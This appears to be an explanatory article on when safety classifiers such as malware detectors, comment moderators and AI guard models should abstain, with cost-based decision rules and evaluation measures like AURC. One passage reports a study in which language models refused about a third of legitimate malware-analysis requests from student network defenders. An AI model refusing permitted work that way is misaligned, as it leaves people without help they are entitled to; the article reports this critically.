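# Abstaining rather than guessing when a safety classifier lacks decisive evidence

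## What it means for a safety classifier to abstain

A safety classifier is a program that sorts items into harmful and harmless. An item may be a file being sent to a computer, a comment under a news article or a request to an AI model. Most safety classifiers give one of these two answers for every item. A classifier that abstains gives no verdict on an item, usually because the evidence does not settle it, and leaves the decision to a person, a slower test or a default rule. Researchers also call this "rejection" or a "reject option". These terms are confusing in this field because the classifier rejects its own prediction, not the file or post.

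Packed program files show why a malware classifier needs a third answer besides "malicious" and "benign". A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original when someone runs it. Software companies pack programs to protect their code from copying, and malware authors do it to hide theirs from scanners. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, found packing in 75% of the malicious files that an anti-malware vendor had collected from its customers, and in up to 50% of the benign ones. They then wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program, and trained a detector on 11,929 benign and 11,929 malicious files that had all gone through it. The detector used static analysis, reading each file without running it. It classified 72.67% of the test files correctly, but mostly because the benign programs in the collection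 happened to be bigger. When the researchers removed file size and entropy (a measure of randomness, which here rose with size) and chose the remaining features from a balanced set of files, accuracy fell to chance, 50%.

A detector with two outputs must still label each of these files "malicious" or "benign." Aghakhani and colleagues write that it "has no choice but to classify" them all as malicious. That label can then mean either that the detector found signs of malware or that it found nothing it could use. Ordinary software can be mislabeled as a result. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida, a commercial packer, and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. For 564 of the 613, more than ten engines reported malware.

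Detectors developed since 2020 still have this weakness. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) ranked the features that static malware classifiers depend on and found that 85–90% of the important ones were unrelated to malicious behaviour. These were traces left by compilers and packing, certificate data and stray strings.

Even so, a detector that abstained on every packed file would abstain far too often, because most off-the-shelf packers leave some usable information behind. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector only on files packed with nine common packers, it wrongly flagged about 12% of benign files and missed about 11% of malicious ones. Those rates are poor for a product but much better than chance. A smaller group of files calls for abstention, and most of the difficulty is in identifying them.

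### Scores, thresholds and two errors

Most of the evidence on abstention comes from three kinds of safety classifier: malware detectors, which classify files; content moderators, which classify what people post; and guard models, which screen the inputs or outputs of another AI model. A guard model can stop a request for bomb-making instructions from reaching a chatbot, or stop the chatbot's answer from reaching the user. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba, notes that existing guards typically output only "safe" or "unsafe".

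A safety classifier usually decides whether an item is harmful or harmless by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. It can make a miss, which means treating a harmful item as harmless, or a false alarm, which means treating a harmless item as harmful.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) is a study of language models as comment moderators. The models scored news comments from Civil Comments, a public collection, and the researchers set the threshold so that each model flagged about 7.5% of comments, the same share as the collection's reference labels. On a sample of 60,668 comments, the model Sonnet caught 38.2% of the toxic ones and flagged 5.0% of the rest, which works out to roughly 2,800 misses and as many false alarms. A lower threshold would reduce misses but add false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. Using two thresholds can reduce both kinds of error, but comments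 that score between them get no verdict.

### A predictor and a selector

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the standard definition of an abstaining, or selective, classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ assigns a class to every case $x$, and the selector $g$ outputs 1 or 0. The classifier returns $f(x)$ when $g(x) = 1$ and "don't know" when $g(x) = 0$.

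In practice, a confidence function often assigns each prediction a value, and the selector accepts the prediction if that value meets a separate threshold. For a neural network, the simplest choice of value is the largest class probability it outputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the value need not be a correct probability, as long as it ranks wrong predictions below right ones.

Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases on which the classifier gives a verdict. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases alone. Suppose a moderator receives 1,000 posts, gives a verdict on 800 and gets 16 of them wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. The other 200 posts have no influence on the 2%, however many of them are harmful, so a low selective risk means little until one also knows the coverage. (Measures such as the AURC combine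 the two over all possible thresholds.)

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the idea on image recognition, using a network that misclassified about 6.5% of pictures when it had to answer every time. They set a target error rate of at most 1%. The network then answered for 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. Their procedure picks the threshold for answering from a sample of labelled cases and guarantees the target with a chosen probability, 99.9% in this experiment. The proof assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the sample, which is reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks but not for malware, because malware authors deliberately change their files to break that assumption.

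Chow's rule sets how much confidence to demand according to how bad errors and abstentions are. A more basic mistake is to measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. A selector for safety has to measure uncertainty about harm, and uncertainty about the label is only a proxy for it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) presents a guard model for Bangla prompts that estimates the probabilities that a prompt is unsafe, safe, or "safe-sensitive", meaning a harmless question on a delicate subject. The guard refuses the prompt if the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it marks the prompt for review if none of the three probabilities exceeds 0.55. Suppose a prompt scores 0.45 for safe, 0.45 for safe-sensitive and 0.10 for unsafe. The guard's estimates make it 90% likely to be harmless, but it goes to review because neither harmless label exceeds 0.55.

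### Ambiguity and novelty

A safety classifier can abstain because a case is ambiguous, meaning the evidence fits both classes, or because it is novel, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gives an example of ambiguity. Two annotators checked text written by language models, including a sentence that told the reader to go back to a certain region. Without the context, they could not decide whether it was abuse or travel advice. They agreed to label such cases as harmless. The automatic moderation tools in the same study output only 1 or 0, so their results do not show which cases were ambiguous. Ambiguous cases made up less than 1% of the model-written answers, but the share among real posts could well differ.

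Guard models that check an answer while it is still being written routinely face ambiguity, because the same opening words can lead to a safe or an unsafe full response (*ProbGuard*, 2026). The text that would settle the question does not exist yet.

Packers also provide a measured example of errors caused by novelty. Aghakhani and colleagues trained their detector on files from eight packers and tested it on files from a ninth. The detector coped with some of the held-out packers, but it raised false alarms on 47% of benign files when the ninth packer was PECompact and on 83% when it was kkrunchy. It had learned to use information, such as version data, that other packers preserve and kkrunchy removes. The detector flagged these benign programs because they had been packed with a tool absent from its training data, not because they were borderline cases.

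Novelty and ambiguity need different remedies. More training examples can fix novelty, but when harmful and harmless items look the same, the classifier needs another kind of evidence. The fully encrypted files from the start of this section illustrate both problems. They are novel to a detector that was not trained on files from the encrypting packer. After training on nearly 24,000 of them, the detector still cannot distinguish the harmful files from the harmless ones, so the remaining problem is ambiguity. Running the program might resolve it, because the program has to decrypt itself to do anything.

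Surveys define ambiguity slightly differently. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, tie it to randomness that no amount of data can remove. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, also include cases where the model is too simple to represent the true boundary between the classes. Both surveys place ambiguous cases near the predictor's decision boundary, so the predictor's own output can be used to detect them. Novel cases lie far from the training data and may also be far from the decision boundary, where the predictor's confidence can be unjustifiably high. Detecting them requires some measure of distance from the training data. A separate filter in front of the predictor can provide this measure, but it will typically miss ambiguous cases because it has no access to the predictor's output.

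### Outputs that resemble abstention

Many classifiers have a label between harmful and harmless, which can be a mild verdict rather than an abstention. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested language models as malware detectors with the labels benign, suspicious, malicious and unknown. "Suspicious" is a mild verdict that raises an alert, and someone is supposed to act on it. "Unknown" means that the evidence is insufficient, and it raises no alert. It is an undetermined verdict, meaning an abstention that the classifier reports as a separate output.

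It is harder to say whether the "controversial" label in Qwen3Guard counts as abstention. The Qwen Team defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply. To produce training examples, the team trained one set of models to lean towards "unsafe" and another to lean towards "safe", then labelled the content they disagreed on as controversial. This method comes close to selecting for ambiguity. In use, however, no case is left open, because strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe. The choice of mode has large effects. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of user prompts, the biggest model's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with 100 as the best value) was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis, another such benchmark, it was 91.4 and 76.0. The two benchmarks evidently set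 different thresholds for harm. "Controversial" therefore marks a disagreement about policy, which an operator can settle once for all cases, and it functions as a level of severity.

A safety classifier's abstention should be distinguished from a refusal, because a language model that declines to examine a suspicious file has reported nothing about it. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes refusals on grounds of potential harm, which is too broad for a safety classifier. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students had sent to three language models of 2024 while defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 34.3% of the requests that concerned malware analysis. Wording made a considerable difference,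 as the models refused 30.5% of requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused students who explained that they had permission more often than those who did not. If a pipeline records such refusals as "undetermined", the label will reflect sensitive vocabulary in the requests rather than doubt about the files.

It is dangerous to mistake silence for a clean result. An antivirus engine that reports nothing may have examined the file and found it harmless, or it may have had too little evidence to judge it. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses*, the technical documentation for VirusTotal-style scan results, lists "harmless" separately from "undetected", which means that the engine "has no opinion about the file". Timeouts, failures and unsupported file types also have their own values. VirusTotal's guide for people who read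 the reports makes the distinction less clear. It explains "Undetected" as the engine not detecting the file as malicious, which most readers would take as good news. In OPSWAT's *Description of Scan Result Codes*, which lists the results of a commercial scanning product, "No Threats Found" also covers an empty file.

In Choi's experiments, eleven of the malicious files produced evidence records so long, up to 25 megabytes, that all six language models failed to return a usable answer. Choi counted these failures as errors that raise no alert. A system that let through every file without an alert would have let through all eleven. An explicit "undetermined" result would not have identified them as malware either, but it would have shown that they had not been assessed.

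### Origins

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a system that reads printed characters should decline to name one, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in general. His optimal rule assumes that one knows the true probabilities, which one never does in practice. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the question for classifiers that learn from data, and described performance by a curve of risk against coverage. According to the theory recounted in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a selective classifier with noise-free data and a finite set of candidate rules can make no errors on the cases it accepts, while its coverage approaches 100% as the training sample grows. Safety data are rarely noise-free, and the encrypted files above are especially far from meeting that condition.

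Geifman and El-Yaniv brought selective classification to deep neural networks in 2017. *LEMON* (2026) uses the same pairing of predictor and selector in text generation. The predictor is a language model that produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The selector checks the text so far and either releases the next token or withholds it and ends the answer.

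## When withholding a verdict costs less than guessing

Under Chow's rule, a classifier clears a case, blocks it or gives no verdict, whichever has the lowest expected loss. In his 1970 paper, Chow treated all errors as equally bad. That rarely suits a safety classifier, because letting ransomware through and blocking a payroll program do very different amounts of damage. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives a version of the rule for unequal losses.

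### The abstention band

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is harmful, $M$ the cost of a miss, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $R$ the price of a review. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Clearing a case is a mistake only if the case is harmful, so the expected cost is $pM$. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Abstaining costs $R$ either way, provided that the reviewer is always right. Abstaining is therefore the cheapest option when

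$$\frac{R}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{R}{F}.$$

Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a miss, 10 to a false alarm and 2 to a review. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter, so the unit could be dollars or minutes. The classifier should clear a case if $p$ is below 0.02, block it if $p$ is above 0.80, and abstain in the range between, called the abstention band.

When both errors carry the same penalty, the band of harm probabilities in which the classifier abstains is symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, and the band runs from 0.20 to 0.80. Making the penalty for misses ten times as large moves only the lower edge, to 0.02, so all the additional reviews go to cases that are probably harmless.

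A classifier that had to answer every time would switch from clearing to blocking at $p = F/(M+F)$, which is about 0.09 here. Guessing has its highest expected cost at that point, where either verdict costs $MF/(M+F)$, or 100 × 10 / 110, about 9.09. If a review costs more than that, the classifier should never abstain. Hu credits this limit to earlier work by Pietraszek.

The limit is always lower than the loss from the less serious error. If a wrongly removed post takes someone only five minutes to restore, a five-minute check beforehand cannot be worthwhile.

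For spam filters, a false alarm is the worse error. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, an early study, treats blocking one legitimate message as being as bad as delivering 999 spam messages. If one delivered spam message counts as a loss of 1, a review is worthwhile only if its own loss is below 0.999. The review would have to be less of a nuisance than one spam message, and most of that nuisance is reading the message, which reviewers have to do anyway. The ratio depends on how the filter operates. *Boosting Trees for Anti-Spam Email Filtering* uses 9 for a semi-automatic filter.

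### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers are not always right. Suppose they miss 20% of the harmful cases they receive and wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones. Abstaining then costs the review price plus the expected cost of their errors:

$$2 + 0.20 \times 100p + 0.05 \times 10(1-p) = 2.5 + 19.5p.$$

Abstaining now has a lower expected loss than clearing when $p$ is above about 0.031, and a lower expected loss than blocking when $p$ is below about 0.254. The range where abstaining is the best choice is less than a third as wide as before.

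| Probability of harm | Clear | Block | Perfect review | Fallible review | Cheapest with fallible reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | Clear |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Abstain |
| 0.20 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | Abstain |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 12.3 | Block |
| 0.90 | 90.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20.1 | Block |

Most of the loss is at the upper end, because a reviewer may clear a harmful case, whereas blocking it can never produce a miss. Even at $p = 0.50$, where doubt is greatest, it is better to block the case than to ask these reviewers.

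Reviewers' mistakes also lower the limit on the review price. If reviewers miss a share $m$ of harmful cases and wrongly block a share $f$ of harmless ones, the limit is $(1 - m - f)$ times the old one, which is 6.82 in the example. If a reviewer decides by flipping a coin, $m + f = 1$, so the limit is zero and review isn't worth paying for.

The same calculation works when the penalty for abstaining depends on what the case turns out to be. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses it for robots that can carry out an instruction, refuse it or ask a question. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry out an unsafe instruction. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute an instruction only if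 the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, and refuse if that probability is below 2/5.

A reviewer's error rates can also change because the classifier abstained. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. When an AI tool withheld its prediction and said it was deferring to them, the figure was 42%, about the same as when the tool showed them wrong predictions (41%). The rate of unneeded treatments stayed near the level without AI. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction was not evidence either way.

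This was an online survey in medicine, and content moderators may behave differently. But most simulations of abstention assume that people decide the remaining cases as they would have without a classifier, and the survey participants did not. If the reviewers in the example missed 31% of harmful cases instead of 20%, the band would shrink again, to between 0.036 and 0.185.

### Targets in place of a review price

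Some operators can estimate all three costs, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) evaluates escalation in content moderation by its overall cost. Others cannot measure a reviewer's hour and a missed threat in the same unit. They can instead set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage within that limit, as in the image-recognition experiment with a 1% target, or set a minimum coverage and minimize error.

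Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that the optimal strategy has the same form in all three formulations. For each case, the classifier finds the verdict with the lower expected cost, gives it if that cost is below a threshold, and abstains if it is above. Cases exactly at the threshold may have to be settled by a random draw. The threshold equals the review price if the operator states one, but depends on the target and the mix of cases if the operator states a target instead. Franc and colleagues define selective risk as the average cost of the verdicts given, which equals the error rate only if every error costs 1.

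A coverage target therefore implies a review cost, even if nobody has stated one. Suppose the operator in the example, again with perfect reviewers, demands so much coverage that the threshold rises from 2 to 5. The band then runs from 0.05 to 0.50, as if a review cost 5. The implied cost also changes with the traffic. If a wave of doubtful posts arrives and the required coverage stays the same, the classifier has to guess on cases it would previously have sent to review.

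Both targets depend on ranking cases by expected cost, and a common measure of confidence, the probability of the likelier class, can rank them differently. The classifier is 92% sure that a post with $p = 0.08$ is harmless, but only 60% sure that a post with $p = 0.40$ is. With a miss cost of 100 and a false-alarm cost of 10, however, the lowest expected cost of a verdict is 8 for the first post and 6 for the second. If reviewers have time for only one, they should get the first post, even though the classifier is more confident about it.

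### Conditions for a benefit

Abstaining is better than guessing only if uncertainty is concentrated in some of the cases, the score identifies those cases, and whoever receives them outperforms the classifier by enough to justify handing them over.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are harmful and abstentions go to the fallible reviewers described above. If every post has the same 1% chance of being harmful, clearing a post has an expected loss of 1 and reviewing it about 2.7. Abstaining therefore cannot help, even though clearing every post misses all 10 harmful ones. If instead the harmful posts are all among 100 identifiable ones, each with a 10% chance of being harmful, guessing on those 100 has an expected loss of at least 900, and reviewing them 445.

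A detector can also be highly uncertain about every file in a group. In the packing experiment, it did no better than chance on the fully encrypted programs, so any abstention threshold would either accept or reject them all. Abstaining on the whole group might still be right, but it amounts to switching the detector off for those files.

Even when doubt is concentrated in a few cases, the confidence score may not identify them. *Boosting Trees for Anti-Spam Email Filtering* compared two spam filters built from decision trees. The filter with the simplest trees had to withhold the least confident 73% of its verdicts before it made no errors on the rest, while the one with deeper trees had to withhold only 23%. The deeper trees' errors were closer to the decision threshold, so withholding the least confident verdicts removed them sooner.

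A ranking that works in testing can fail later. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong one. They give five reasons real classifiers fall short: noise in the labels, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and imperfect training or changed data. The shortfall grew when they tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Abstention no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence. Good results on last year's malware are therefore weak evidence that the ranking will hold up. However, Rabanser and Papernot count all errors equally, and they say their analysis needs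 extending to cases where some errors are worse than others.

The remaining condition concerns the recipient. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a language model should hand a task to a stronger one that also makes mistakes. Once the weaker model has finished its answer, it should hand over if its probability of being right is below

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L},$$

where $q$ is the stronger model's accuracy, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over and $L$ the cost of an error. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and handing over costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 80%.

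Shaikh's basic model assumes that the recipient is equally accurate on every case. This is doubtful for the cases a safety classifier passes on. Some are hard only for the classifier, such as slang that a moderator knows, but others are hard for anyone with the same evidence. An analyst who doesn't run a fully encrypted program in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) can judge it no better than the detector can, and the 90% accuracy figure from ordinary files does not apply.

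### Why the rule needs a trustworthy probability

So far $p$ has been known, but in practice it is only an estimate. The estimate does not have to be exact if $p$ is far from both edges of the band. At $p = 0.30$ in the original example, an error of 0.10 in either direction does not change the decision.

Near the lower edge of the abstention range, a small error in the estimated chance of harm can change the decision. The classifier has to distinguish a 1% chance, where it should clear the case, from a 3% chance, where it should abstain. Checking that it can do this takes a lot of labelled data. If 2% of cases with a certain score are harmful, a random sample of 100 cases with that score has a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones.

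The proportion of harmful files in the training data can cause much larger errors. Researchers often train detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless files, as in the packing experiment. Suppose such a detector gives a file a 0.80 probability of being harmful, which is correct for an evenly mixed collection. If only 1% of files are harmful where the detector is used, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability to 0.039. This correction moves the file from the threshold for blocking to near the threshold for clearing.

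DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, analysed what happens when a model misjudges its chance of being right and both kinds of error are equally bad. If an error is four times as bad as escalation, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. A model that overestimates this chance by ten points in effect uses a threshold of 65%, and the expected loss rises with the size of the bias. They then tested eight language models on predicting human decisions, including whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

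An average can hide this problem. On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A moderation team relying on the average would have used an overconfident model without knowing it.

Probabilities can also be too coarse for the rule. Derner estimated them partly by sampling each robot model's answer ten times. The ten answers were often unanimous, and a unanimous vote does not distinguish near certainty from moderate confidence. When the vote was the only evidence, the gate for two of the six model configurations never executed a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote did not raise the estimated probability above the threshold. Combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility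 and risk solved the problem.

Operators can recalibrate the probabilities, or they can leave $p$ aside and choose the thresholds with the lowest cost on labelled data. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tried the second approach with a single threshold. It computed the theoretical threshold for a range of error costs and found that one chosen from the data had a lower cost in practice. Such thresholds depend on the data used to choose them, however, and an operator whose costs change has to search again.

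Telling a language model the penalties is a poor substitute for applying the decision rule outside the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models the probability of being right and told them that an error carried four times the penalty of escalating. Without extended reasoning, this statement of the penalties barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, raising the share of choices with the lower expected penalty from 62.0% to 63.9%. With reasoning as well, it reached 78.8%, and GPT-5-mini reached 87.1%. These are still modest results for a comparison of two numbers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for errors rose, even when instructed to consult their own confidence. Applying the decision rule outside the model, using the confidence the models had stated, produced significant gains. Training does not reliably remove the weakness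 either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work in which models trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt still ignored it. It seems better to ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary code compare the expected penalties.

### Too little data to judge

Sometimes the training data are too sparse to support any estimate. Suppose they contain only five files like the one at hand, all harmless. The observed frequency of harm is $p = 0$, so the classifier clears the file. But if every rate of harm seemed equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1/7, or about 0.14, that the file is harmful, which is well inside the band for abstaining. With 5,000 harmless files, the probability would be about 0.0002.

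Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, treat this lack of data as a separate reason to abstain. They measure it by expected regret, the extra loss expected from the classifier's verdict compared with that of a predictor that knew the true probabilities. The classifier abstains when the expected regret exceeds a set threshold.

Two files with $p = 0.50$ show how this differs from Chow's rule. One resembles thousands of labelled files, half of which were harmful. The other resembles nothing in the training data, and two equally plausible models give it probabilities of harm of 1 and 0. With the costs used above, blocking has the lower expected cost for both files, at 5. For the familiar file, a predictor with the true probabilities would also block at an expected cost of 5, so the regret is zero. For the unfamiliar file, that predictor would choose the correct verdict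 and incur no cost, so the regret is 5. If abstaining costs 2, the regret rule blocks the familiar file and abstains on the unfamiliar one, whereas Chow's rule, with a perfect reviewer, abstains on both.

A safety classifier can benefit from using both rules. The regret rule identifies cases where more labelled examples would improve the verdict, but it requires a guess on the familiar file, even if a sandbox could settle the question at a cost of 2. Chow's rule sends that file to the sandbox but doesn't show the operator which kind of doubt is involved.

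Franc and Paplham tested their rule only on simulated data, by fitting curves to noisy points. Their rule had the lowest regret at every training set size, although a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well with very little data. They could calculate the regret exactly in this simple problem, but doing so for a large neural network would require heavy approximation, which they leave to future work.

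## How to score a classifier that may abstain

Any classifier can raise its accuracy by giving verdicts only on easy cases, so comparing error rates can mislead unless the classifiers judge the same share of items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave language models about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and recorded each model's verdict and confidence. When the models had to judge every item, Qwen2.5-32B got 13.6% wrong and Gemma-2-9B got 17.3% wrong. When each model was scored only on the half of the items where its confidence was highest, Qwen got 4.4% wrong and Gemma got 8.4% wrong. Qwen was better in both cases, but comparing Gemma's 8.4% on half the items with Qwen's 13.6% on all of them would make Gemma look better.

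Along with coverage, it helps to report the error rate expected from random abstention. Dropping cases at random doesn't change the expected error rate, so any improvement over it comes from the confidence score. At half coverage, the improvement in Hu's test ranged from 7.4 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B to 13.5 for Mistral-7B. OLMo still got 24.7% of its most confident half wrong, a higher error rate than Gemma had on all cases.

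### The risk-coverage curve

A classifier's error rate depends on the threshold at which it abstains. The image network that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested got 1.5% of its answers wrong when it answered for 84.7% of the pictures, and 4.9% wrong when it answered for 96.0%. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for all thresholds. To draw it, one sorts the decisions from most to least confident, accepts the first, then the first two, and so on, each time computing the error rate among the accepted decisions.

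*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. The network's error rate was about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage. With a perfect ordering, which ranks every right decision above every wrong one, it would have made no errors until coverage passed 71%.

Ten decisions are enough to work through the arithmetic. Suppose the fifth and ninth most confident decisions are wrong.

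| Decisions accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.2 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over the ten coverage levels:

$$\frac{0+0+0+0+0.200+0.167+0.143+0.125+0.222+0.200}{10} \approx 0.106.$$

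A lower AURC is better. The best ordering of the same decisions would put the two errors last, at ranks 9 and 10, for an AURC of (0.111 + 0.200)/10, or about 0.031. The actual AURC is 0.075 higher, and this gap is called the excess AURC, or E-AURC. A random ordering has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, 0.200, so this confidence score is a little over halfway from random to perfect.

Geifman and colleagues introduced E-AURC so that researchers could compare confidence scores across different problems, but it only partly achieves this because it still depends on the classifier's error rate $r$. In a large test set, the best possible AURC is about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, so a random ordering has an E-AURC of about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. This is 0.02 for a classifier with 2% errors and 0.18 for one with 20%. Both orderings are uninformative, yet the first has a much better (lower) score, which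 even beats the 0.075 of the partly informative ordering above. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) therefore interpret E-AURC alongside a measure of detection performance when they evaluate malware detectors in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*.

AURC figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the risk-coverage curve with straight lines instead of averaging them, and divides by the width of the range covered. According to the paper, pooling the predictions of five separately trained models can also give a quite different AURC from the average of the models' individual AURCs.

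Tied confidences also make the score unreliable, especially when a language model gives its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. If all ten decisions above had the same confidence, a program that left them in file order could produce a score anywhere from 0.031 to 0.486, depending on where the errors were. Herzog and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all orderings of the tied cases, which gives 0.200 here.

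### How much a confident error should count

AURC gives confident errors the most weight. Once a threshold admits an error, every looser threshold admits it too. In a set of $n$ decisions, an error at rank $k$ adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$$

to the AURC. With ten decisions, this is 0.293 at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5 and 0.010 at rank 10. The error at rank 1 counts at all ten coverage levels, and at the lowest of them it is the only accepted decision, so the selective risk there is 100%.

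Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that AURC is a weighted error rate whose weights average 1. In the limit of unlimited data, the weight of an error is $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, and the weights have no upper limit.

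Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They accept selective risk as a measure at a fixed threshold, where a user needs to know how far to trust a verdict the classifier has given. They argue against averaging it over all thresholds, because the purpose is then to assess the system before anyone knows which cases it will accept. They propose generalized risk instead, which is the number of errors among accepted cases divided by the number of all cases, including those without a verdict. The last column of the table shows generalized risk.

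The area under that curve is the AUGRC. A plain average of the column gives 0.08. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.07, which agrees with the formula in the paper:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy (0.8 in this example) and $A$ is the probability that a wrong decision has lower confidence than a right one (11/16). In the plain average, an error at rank 1, the most confident, adds 0.10, and one at rank 10, the least confident, adds 0.01. The first counts ten times as much as the second, compared with 29 times in AURC.

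The two measures can rank confidence scores differently. Suppose one score puts the two errors among ten decisions at ranks 1 and 10, and another puts them at ranks 4 and 5. The second score is better on AURC (0.194 to 0.303), but the first is better on AUGRC computed as a plain average (0.11 to 0.13). An operator who accepts only the top 30% should prefer the second score, because none of those decisions are errors, while an operator who accepts between 50% and 90% should prefer the first, because only one error is accepted instead of two.

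Traub and colleagues found such disagreements in practice. They ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. On one dataset, AURC ranked one method above another that had higher accuracy and a better ordering, because the second method had made a few very confident errors. The images it misclassified so confidently were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Disputed labels in a moderation benchmark could distort AURC rankings in the same way.

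The argument for AURC is that abstention cannot catch confident errors. If a detector confidently clears a malicious app, the app never reaches an analyst at any reasonable threshold. Herzog and colleagues chose E-AURC for this reason, although it ranked their malware detectors much as AUGRC did (rank correlation 0.91). AURC seems the better choice when labels are reliable and the classifier will answer only the cases it is most confident about, and AUGRC when labels are noisy or coverage will be high.

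An operator who has chosen a coverage level should look at the error rate at that level. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a policy can have a good area under the curve because it does best at 50–70% coverage, yet still be worse than another policy at 80%.

In their usual form, both areas give a miss and a false alarm the same weight. In the ten-decision example, suppose the error at rank 5 is a miss with a cost of 100 and the error at rank 9 is a false alarm with a cost of 10. Replacing the error rate with the average cost gives an area of 8.7. Swapping the two errors lowers that area to 3.0 but leaves AURC at 0.106.

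### Counting undetermined verdicts

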